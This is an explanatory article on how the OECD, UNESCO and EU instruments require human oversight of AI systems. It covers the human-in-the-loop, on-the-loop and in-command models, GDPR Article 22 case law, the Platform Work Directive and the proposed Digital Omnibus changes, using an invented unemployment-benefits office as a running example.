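# Human oversight of AI in the OECD, UNESCO and EU instruments: human-in-the-loop and human-in-command

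## What human oversight means, and which instruments ask for it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, step in when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. The first AI standard agreed between governments was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy states. Since it was revised in 2024, the Recommendation has called for everyone who builds or runs AI systems to provide safeguards such as "capacity for human agency and oversight". The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. The European Union (EU) began with expert guidelines in 2019 and adopted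 a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024.

Human agency, a term that usually appears alongside oversight, is people's ability to make their own informed choices when they use an AI system or when one affects them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a group of outside experts wrote, combine the two in a single requirement, though they are separate things. An office can oversee its software by carefully checking every output, but the people it serves still lack agency if they never learn that software played a part in their case and so cannot object.

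### Twenty wrong refusals a day

In an invented example, a public office that pays unemployment benefit uses an AI system to read applications. The system marks 100 of them a day for refusal. In 80 of these the applicant does not qualify, but in the other 20 the applicant does, and nobody in the office knows which 20 they are. Unless somebody steps in, 5,000 people will lose money they are legally owed over 250 working days. Who should be able to step in, and what should they be able to do?

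In one form of human oversight, a case handler opens each application the system has marked and confirms or overturns the refusal before the letter is sent. The handler acts on individual decisions, and only this form of oversight can prevent harm to a particular applicant. The handler needs both time and authority. A handler with 100 files and an eight-hour day has under five minutes for each. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires that the people who oversee certain systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation.

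A supervisor can instead act on the running system without finding the 20 errors. If each day she has ten of the 100 marked files reassessed from scratch by staff who do not see the system's verdict, she will have 50 reassessed files after a five-day week. She should expect about ten errors among them, enough to show that something is badly wrong. The sample directly catches only about two of each day's 20 errors, so it is useful mainly because she can then suspend the system, have it repaired, or send all the files to people. The OECD text calls for mechanisms of this sort, so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, and Article 14 includes a "stop" button or something similar.

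The head of the office or the ministry, above both of them, decides whether to use the system and for what. They might decide that one wrong refusal in five is intolerable and scrap it, or let it approve the clear cases and leave every possible refusal to staff, since a wrong approval costs public money but a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent. Under the UNESCO text, anyone choosing an AI system should be able to justify it as appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

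Policy writers use three terms for these arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes or, in stricter usage, must approve each one before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human in command, people oversee everything the system does and its effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. The EU's expert group defined all three more fully and somewhat more broadly.

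None of the three powers replaces the others. The handler can overturn any refusal in the cases she handles, but she may have no say over whether the system runs tomorrow. The minister can abolish the system next year, but that won't help the 20 people it made wrong decisions about on Tuesday.

Applicants can also act, if they have enough information. The OECD principles call for information that lets people harmed by an AI system challenge its output. UNESCO adds that people should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. But applicants who believe a refusal applied the rules correctly have no reason to appeal, so an appeal process does not help them.

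So far we have assumed that the handler judges each file independently. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says, and a handler in the benefits office could easily develop it. If she confirms every refusal without reading the file, she is right 80 times out of 100, and if people who are wrongly refused seldom appeal, she will rarely hear about the other 20. Article 14 names automation bias and says overseers must be able to stay aware of it, especially where a system supplies recommendations for people to decide on. Experiments can test whether awareness is enough.

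### Where "the loop" comes from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot be completed without them, as when someone steers a car. By the 1970s computers could complete the loop alone for short periods, and engineers needed terms for the part people still played.

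In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people control remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They focused largely on supervisory control, in which a machine works by itself for a while under restricted conditions and a person watches, occasionally taking over or giving it new instructions. Engineers remember the report for its ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer decides, acts, and determines whether to tell people. Levels five and six bear most on oversight. At level five the computer chooses an action and carries it out if a person approves, while at level six it carries the action out unless a person vetoes it in time.

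In the benefits office, this is the difference between a refusal letter that waits for a signature and one that goes out at five o'clock unless somebody stops it. The handler's formal powers look much the same in both arrangements, but the effect of her doing nothing is opposite. If she is ill for a day, the first arrangement leaves 100 people waiting, and the second wrongly refuses 20 of them.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation may leave people with a job they cannot do well. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, she argued, and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody designed as a job. These tend to include the hardest task, taking over when something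 has gone wrong. Because skills decay without use, an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may have become inexperienced, and will discover this in an emergency, when the task calls for more skill than usual. Later generations of operators will also lack the experience of doing the work by hand that the first generation had.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, she wrote, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If managers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, weighing more factors and doing so faster, then even an attentive operator cannot check its decisions one by one. The operator can only judge whether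 they look acceptable in general.

The vigilance studies apply less well to an office because they concern rare events. With 20 errors in 100, a handler who reads the files properly will meet one every half hour or so. The loss of practice applies better, because handlers who only confirm or overturn a machine's proposals stop assessing applications from the beginning, and they need that skill to see that a proposal is wrong. Improving the system would also make checking harder. With one error in 100, far fewer people would suffer, but the handler would be much closer to the operator watching a dial that never moves. Bainbridge similarly concluded that in industry the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training operators. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators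 if that was impossible.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" became political terms in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The organisation wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explained that it counted as fully autonomous some weapons that technically have a person on the loop, because supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. The same doubt applies to a case handler who approves 100 files without examining them.

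Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense chose different language. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the phrase and does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders still cite this nonexistent requirement.

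Rules on civilian AI mostly use the same method as the directive. The OECD text calls for oversight "in a manner appropriate to the context", and Article 14 calls for measures commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Neither contains the phrase "human-in-the-loop". The European Commission's expert guidelines use it, along with the other two labels, to describe ways to achieve oversight. Whether a text requires a person to approve each decision therefore depends on what it obliges people to do, not on which labels it uses.

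### The instruments and their legal force

Six instruments matter here. Three are recommendations or guidelines that nobody can enforce in court, and three are EU laws.

| Instrument | Date | Author | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 2016, applicable since 2018 | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Organisations that process personal data | Binding |
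| Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI | April 2019 | High-Level Expert Group on AI, for the European Commission | Developers and users of AI | Not binding |
| Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | May 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | OECD Council | Adhering states; all "AI actors" | Not binding; a political commitment |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | UNESCO General Conference | Member states; guidance for all "AI actors" | Voluntary |
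| AI Act | 2024, amended 2026 | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Mainly providers and deployers of AI systems | Binding, in stages |
| Platform Work Directive | 2024 | European Parliament and Council of the EU | EU member states, which must impose its duties on digital labour platforms | Binding, through national law |

Neither text is binding, but governments are still expected to act on both. States that adhere to an OECD recommendation are expected to do their best to carry it out, and the organisation reports on their progress. UNESCO recommends that its members take whatever steps are needed, including legislation, and addresses them both as lawmakers and as users of AI. Both organisations therefore had bodies such as a public benefits office in mind. But neither text gives individuals a legal claim, so an applicant among the 20 cannot have the refusal set aside in court on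 the basis of an OECD principle.

The binding laws are narrower. The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement. It would cover the benefits office if its letters went out without human review, but it is harder to say whether it would if a handler glanced at them first. The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as food delivery and taxi apps, so it does not apply to the 20.

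The AI Act divides its duties between those who make an AI system and those who use it. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A benefits office that buys its software is a deployer, and it is also a provider if it commissions the software and runs it under its own name. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that place a system on the EU market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

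Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, the class on which the Act places its strictest requirements for permitted uses. Some belong to regulated products such as medical devices. Others serve listed purposes in eight sensitive areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential public services. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out all eight. The invented office falls under essential public services. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of worked examples, classes as high-risk a system that analyses unemployment benefit claims and only recommends an outcome to a case handler, so a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision.

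The office's supplier has no duty under Article 14 yet, because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk obligations. The regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduce in full, entered into force on 27 July 2026. For systems in the eight areas, those obligations start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

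## The right to a human decision in EU data protection and platform work law

Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, has applied since 25 May 2018, so the invented benefits office would be under a binding rule on human involvement well before December 2027. The article covers fixed-rule software as well as AI, provided the software processes personal data. The office's main difficulty would be working out how much a handler has to do before the law treats a refusal as a human decision.

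### From French law to the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule back to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of that law covered decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. Courts could not base these decisions on an automated profile of someone's personality, while public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile only if the decision also had another basis.

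The EU extended the idea to all its member states in 1995, in Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, its first general data protection law. People gained a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their performance at work or their creditworthiness. When the European Commission explained its draft in 1992, it warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The rule did not clearly deal with this automation bias, because an official who always deferred to the computer could argue that his decisions did not rest "solely" on it.

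The GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016, kept the word "solely" from the 1995 directive. Article 22 added an exception for people who consent and explicit references to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The GDPR also binds organisations directly, whereas the directive relied on each member state to pass its own law.

### The conditions and exceptions of Article 22

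Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affects them. Regulators have always read it as a prohibition, although the text describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, which might suggest that someone has to object first. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, agreed with the regulators in 2023. The office must therefore comply even if none of the 20 applicants it wrongly refuses each day ever learns that software was involved.

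The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wrote the guidelines on the word "solely" in 2017 and revised them in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result.

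The handler in the benefits office has the authority to overturn a refusal, and she presumably knows the rules on unemployment benefit. She can consider all the relevant data only if she reads the file and not just the system's verdict, and she has under five minutes for each application. The guidelines set no minimum time or expected rate of disagreement, but her record would still be evidence. The system wrongly marks about 400 applications for refusal in a month of 20 working days, and if she had overturned none of them, the office would struggle to show that she had any influence.

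The condition about effects is easier to apply. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, and Rijo gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example. The GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. The Working Party's guidelines add general considerations, such as how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them.

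An organisation may still leave such a decision to a computer in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly. The guidelines describe an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to discard the irrelevant ones, because its staff could not read them all. A benefits office would normally need a law authorising automated decisions, because it has no contract with the applicants, and people who depend on an authority for their income are hardly free to refuse consent.

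Under Article 22 of the GDPR, organisations that rely on contract or consent to make solely automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to EU guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and should reassess all the information, including anything the person has added. This review happens after the decision and only on request. Where a law authorises the automated decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, although the Court of Justice has since counted human intervention among those the law must contain. The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, which organisations can use in solely automated decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

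Other articles of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about decisions covered by Article 22 and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company that persuades a court that a human made the decision may therefore also avoid having to explain its software. Many of the disputes below began when somebody asked for an explanation.

### Passenger data: what a human check must include

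The Court of Justice gave its fullest account of human review in a case about a different law. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data on flights into and out of the EU to a national unit, whose computers compare it with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive already required staff to review each match individually by non-automated means, and prohibited authorities from taking a seriously adverse decision based only on the automated result. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether such a system was compatible with the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection.

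In case C-817/19, decided on 21 June 2022, the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six automated matches in 2018 and 2019. The suitability of the whole system therefore depended essentially on this human review. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match correctly identifies someone who may be involved in a serious offence. Reviewers must document their work so that others can verify its lawfulness. The Court also expected authorities to prefer the reviewer's result over the computer's where appropriate.

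Officers who review passenger data have an advantage over the benefits handler because they would soon notice the errors if they confirmed every match. A handler who confirms everything is right 80 times out of 100, while an officer who did so would be wrong at least five times out of six. The Court's figures show that human review can remove many false alarms when staff expect them, but they are much weaker evidence about review of a system that is usually right.

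The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention and review, because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court considered opacity a further problem because, if nobody can find out why a program produced a match, the reviewer has little to check and the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court. This part of the ruling concerns only passenger data, so it does not ban machine learning in banks or benefits offices, but the same difficulty arises wherever a reviewer sees a result without the reasons for it.

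### Credit scores: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against the company, and the applicant went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

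SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision about the loan. The Wiesbaden court pointed out that the bank could not explain the score, and that SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so if Article 22 did not apply to it. The court therefore asked whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another act on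 it. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that the relevant provision was valid.

The court did not specify how often a bank must follow a score before it draws on it strongly. It did establish that the steps before a human's final decision can still fall under Article 22. If an outside company marked the office's applications for refusal and the handler confirmed nearly all of them, the company could no longer defend itself just by pointing to her signature. The ruling is less helpful to an office that runs its own software, because the older question of whether the handler's involvement is meaningful remains.

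A later case, C-203/22, arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough if the person cannot understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this guidance three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

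### Drivers whom an app dismissed

Software at Uber, the ride-hailing company, flagged unusual behaviour by drivers, and a risk team in Kraków investigated suspected fraud before the company deactivated their accounts. Drivers from Britain and Portugal who had lost their accounts this way sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In 2021 the district court accepted that the team's involvement took the decisions outside Article 22.

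The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers before deactivating their accounts. In effect the court applied the Working Party's test and required the company to prove that it had met it. A company with a real review process can do this with staff records, case notes and evidence of overturned decisions, but having a team and a written procedure is probably not enough.

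In related cases against Uber and its Indian competitor Ola, decided the same day, the court ruled on drivers' requests for information. It treated several routine automated processes as decisions under Article 22, including ride allocation, fare calculation, and scores for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The companies had to explain them and could not invoke trade secrets to refuse altogether. These rulings affect daily work much more than the one on deactivation, because the software allocates rides and sets prices all day. No company could have an employee consider every one of these decisions.

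Regulators have since tried to describe meaningful review in more practical terms. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's 2025 guidance covers the reviewers, the design of the technology, the process and its governance. Time pressure or a confusing interface can make review meaningless even when the reviewer has ample formal powers. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a briefing on human oversight of automated decisions. The EDPS questioned the assumption that adding a person makes a system safe and warned that doing so can create false confidence. Neither document creates new law, but a regulator that has published such advice will find it easier to reject a token reviewer.

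In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly 825 million euros. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, this was the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The EDPB's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes how Uber automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

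Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A chance to complain afterwards would not have been enough, since a suspended driver loses income as soon as the account closes. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling on the fine.

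### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, should soon give couriers and drivers a more specific rule to rely on. It covers digital labour platforms, which are companies that use apps or websites to organise work people do for customers. Its rules on automated systems protect the self-employed as well as employees. They also restrict the data platforms may collect and, for instance, prohibit them from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

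Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This is a human-in-the-loop requirement in the strict sense. The provision has no equivalent of the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, consent and national law, so a platform could not ask a courier to agree at sign-up to automatic suspension.

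The rest of Article 10 requires platforms to oversee the effects of individual decisions that their systems take or support, and to evaluate them at least every two years with workers' representatives involved. Platforms need enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these employees from dismissal and other adverse treatment for doing their job, a safeguard that Article 22 lacks. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or ending its use.

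Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person to discuss it with. If a platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Article 11 does not apply to workers who count as business users under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaints procedure.

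The phrase "taken or supported" avoids much of the argument about "solely", because a courier can ask for reasons without first proving that no human was involved. But Article 10(5) does not define what it means for a human being to take a decision. An employee who clicks "confirm" on a list of suspensions has literally taken each decision. Courts will have to decide whether that is enough, and the Amsterdam judgment gives them grounds to rule that it is not.

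Most workers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consulting unions and employers or had published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported the day before the deadline that France was still drafting its legislation. In November, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) noted that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had called on the federal government to present a bill.

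On the day of the deadline, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. This pressure may eventually help the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms. Until the other 23 member states pass their laws, couriers in those countries whose accounts are suspended by software have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national labour law.

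### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR rule may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes it from the AI omnibus, which the Commission proposed at the same time and which is already law.

The Commission's draft replaces the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. Organisations could make solely automated decisions with significant effects only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The main practical change is that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Having enough staff to read loan applications would not, by itself, prevent a bank from relying on the contract exception. People would keep the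 rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

Supporters argue that this would make the law clearer. Organisations now have to guess how impractical human decisions must be before automation counts as necessary, and some businesses worry that regulators will interpret the article too broadly. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, defended the Commission's wider programme in November 2026 by saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation", quoted by Duball in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. There is a reasonable case for automation where a hurried clerk would add nothing to the decision. For example, an instant decision with a proper right of review could serve a loan applicant better than a week's wait for a clerk to sign off without checking.

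AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. The EDPB and the EDPS want the law to keep a prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The digital rights network EDRi said in *The Digital Omnibus* that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's main safeguards. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the package as a whole would weaken workers' data protection rights.

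AK Europa's description goes somewhat further than the wording of the proposal, which would still forbid solely automated decisions outside the three exceptions. But contracts govern most private dealings in which such decisions matter, including loans, insurance and work through apps, and the change would make it easier for companies in these areas to let a computer decide first and offer human review afterwards. Uber could argue that it had to deactivate drivers automatically to perform its contracts with them, though it would still have to tell them about the automated decisions. The change would affect the benefits office little, because the office relies on a law rather than a contract.

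The United Kingdom has already gone further. According to Rijo, its version of the GDPR has generally allowed significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026 if organisations provide safeguards, with stricter treatment for sensitive data. Britain thus relies less on a human taking part before a decision and more on people objecting afterwards.

EU governments have shown little enthusiasm for changing Article 22. An early compromise draft in the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to drop the proposed rewrite, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Business federations complained in the *Joint Business Statement* (2026) that a later draft from June had retreated too far from simplification in general. Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes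 that position on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to automated decisions. This is consistent with the rewrite having stayed out, but does not prove it.

The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package and that the Council's document gave no date for a vote. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only after Parliament votes, so as of December 2026 Article 22 still has its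 2016 wording.

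## Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command: the EU definitions of 2017 to 2020

Article 22 of the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive deal mostly with a person's role in individual decisions. The term "human-in-command" entered EU policy with a broader demand, that people should decide which tasks to give to AI. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other organised groups, made this demand in an opinion of 31 May 2017. The committee chose the subject itself and adopted the opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The rapporteur, the member responsible for preparing the opinion, was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the Workers' Group.

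### The demand of 2017

The EESC's opinion *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017, Polish edition) recommends an approach in which machines remain machines and people can keep control of them at all times. Muller said in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence* that she meant not only technical control but also a say over "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". Her examples were whether AI should do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. A stop button does not settle these questions, because it only lets someone halt a machine that somebody else has already decided to use. The committee therefore wanted policymakers to establish which decisions AI may take, which it may not, and when human intervention is desirable or compulsory.

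The opinion also applied the term to individual workers. The committee wrote that employees should help develop the AI systems they work with, so that they keep enough autonomy and control and still enjoy their work. A year later Muller gave the term a third sense, as Solal (2018) reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. Where the risk was high, a human should decide, perhaps with a machine's help. Elsewhere the machine could decide if a human could explain its reasons, which required a human to be "in command". One of these three kinds of command can easily exist without the others. A parliament could debate and approve the use of AI in benefits offices, while the case handlers had no control over their work and did not know why the system refused anyone.

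The committee was partly reacting to the European Parliament, which in February 2017 had asked the European Commission to look into a new legal status for robots. *Civil law rules on robotics*, Parliament's summary of the resolution, says the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution itself, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), argues that existing liability rules work when a victim can trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. If a robot makes its own decisions, there may be no such person.

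The EESC opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI. Liability law prevents harm because manufacturers expect to pay for the harm their products cause, and a manufacturer who could shift that risk onto the robot would have less reason to be careful. The committee also rejected a comparison some people had made between legal personality for robots and limited liability for companies, arguing that a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. That claim is doubtful, since limited liability exists so that shareholders need not pay a company's debts, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

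Robohub's *Livestream committee to take stance in the European debate on artificial intelligence* (2017) announced on the day of the vote that committee members would express conflicting views, especially on legal personality. The committee partly agreed with Parliament, whose resolution also called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", so its demand for permanent control was not new. The committee mainly added that people should control whether and where AI is used, and that responsibility should stay with them.

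Some experts wanted a "kill switch" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The committee considered the subject important but thought the debate about it was overshadowing the AI already in use, for example in police work and in assessing mortgage and insurance applications.

### From the 2018 draft to the 2019 guidelines

In March 2018 the European Commission announced that it would set up a group of experts on AI. According to EU Reporter, Muller welcomed this as a response to the EESC's requests, which included a European code of ethics. She became one of the group's 52 members. In October the EESC asked the Commission to define the relations between people and machines in detail in the coming guidelines, so that people would not end up subordinate (Agence Europe, 2018). In January a position paper by the EESC (2019) repeated the call for a human-in-command approach.

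A month before that, the High-Level Expert Group on AI had published its first attempt, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The draft lists ten requirements in alphabetical order, and the fourth is "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". It contains none of the three models. The group wrote that the right form of governance depends on what the system does, how much it affects people and how autonomous it is. It said that systems with more impact on society need more or earlier human intervention, and that anyone who uses an AI system, particularly at work, should be allowed to depart from what it recommends or decides.

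A footnote sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a program responds to inputs exactly as its developers wrote it to. At the highest, a machine works from its own model of the world and has to understand rules and conventions. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of 1978 described how a person and a computer share a task, whereas these five describe only how sophisticated the machine is. They would not help the benefits office much, because a program, whether very simple or very advanced, can either send out refusals that nobody has looked at or wait for a signature.

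More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft during a six-week consultation, and the group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It had reduced the ten requirements to seven, put "Human agency and oversight" first, and replaced the five levels with three forms of human oversight. "In the loop" and "on the loop" were already common terms in the debate on weapons. "In command" was probably added because Muller was a member of the group.

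### The three definitions

The guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system". A system can meet this definition without a person approving each decision. An office where refusals go out at five o'clock unless a handler stops them meets it, as does one where each refusal needs a signature. The group added that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A spam filter, for instance, sorts messages faster than anyone could read them, and few people would want a stranger to read their email. Automatic emergency braking would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval.

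The EU definition of human-on-the-loop is the capability for humans to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. Human Rights Watch had used the term in 2012 for weapons whose operator could override them. The EU definition places intervention in the design phase and, read literally, gives the person monitoring the running system no power to intervene. The experts can hardly have intended this, since monitoring is pointless if nobody can act on it, but an organisation that relies on the definition has to add that power itself.

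Human-in-command is the capability to oversee an AI system's overall activity, including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. This can include deciding not to use the system, setting how much discretion people have while using it, or ensuring that someone can override its decisions.

Muller's "if, when and how" is recognisable here, but in 2017 she was talking about the choices of society as a whole, while the guidelines address the organisations that develop and use AI. The person in command is therefore most naturally a manager, and deciding whether to use AI at all has become something that command "can include". An unemployed person has no part in this kind of command unless the manager gives them one. The guidelines also say that public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight in line with their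 mandate, which adds a check from outside the organisation.

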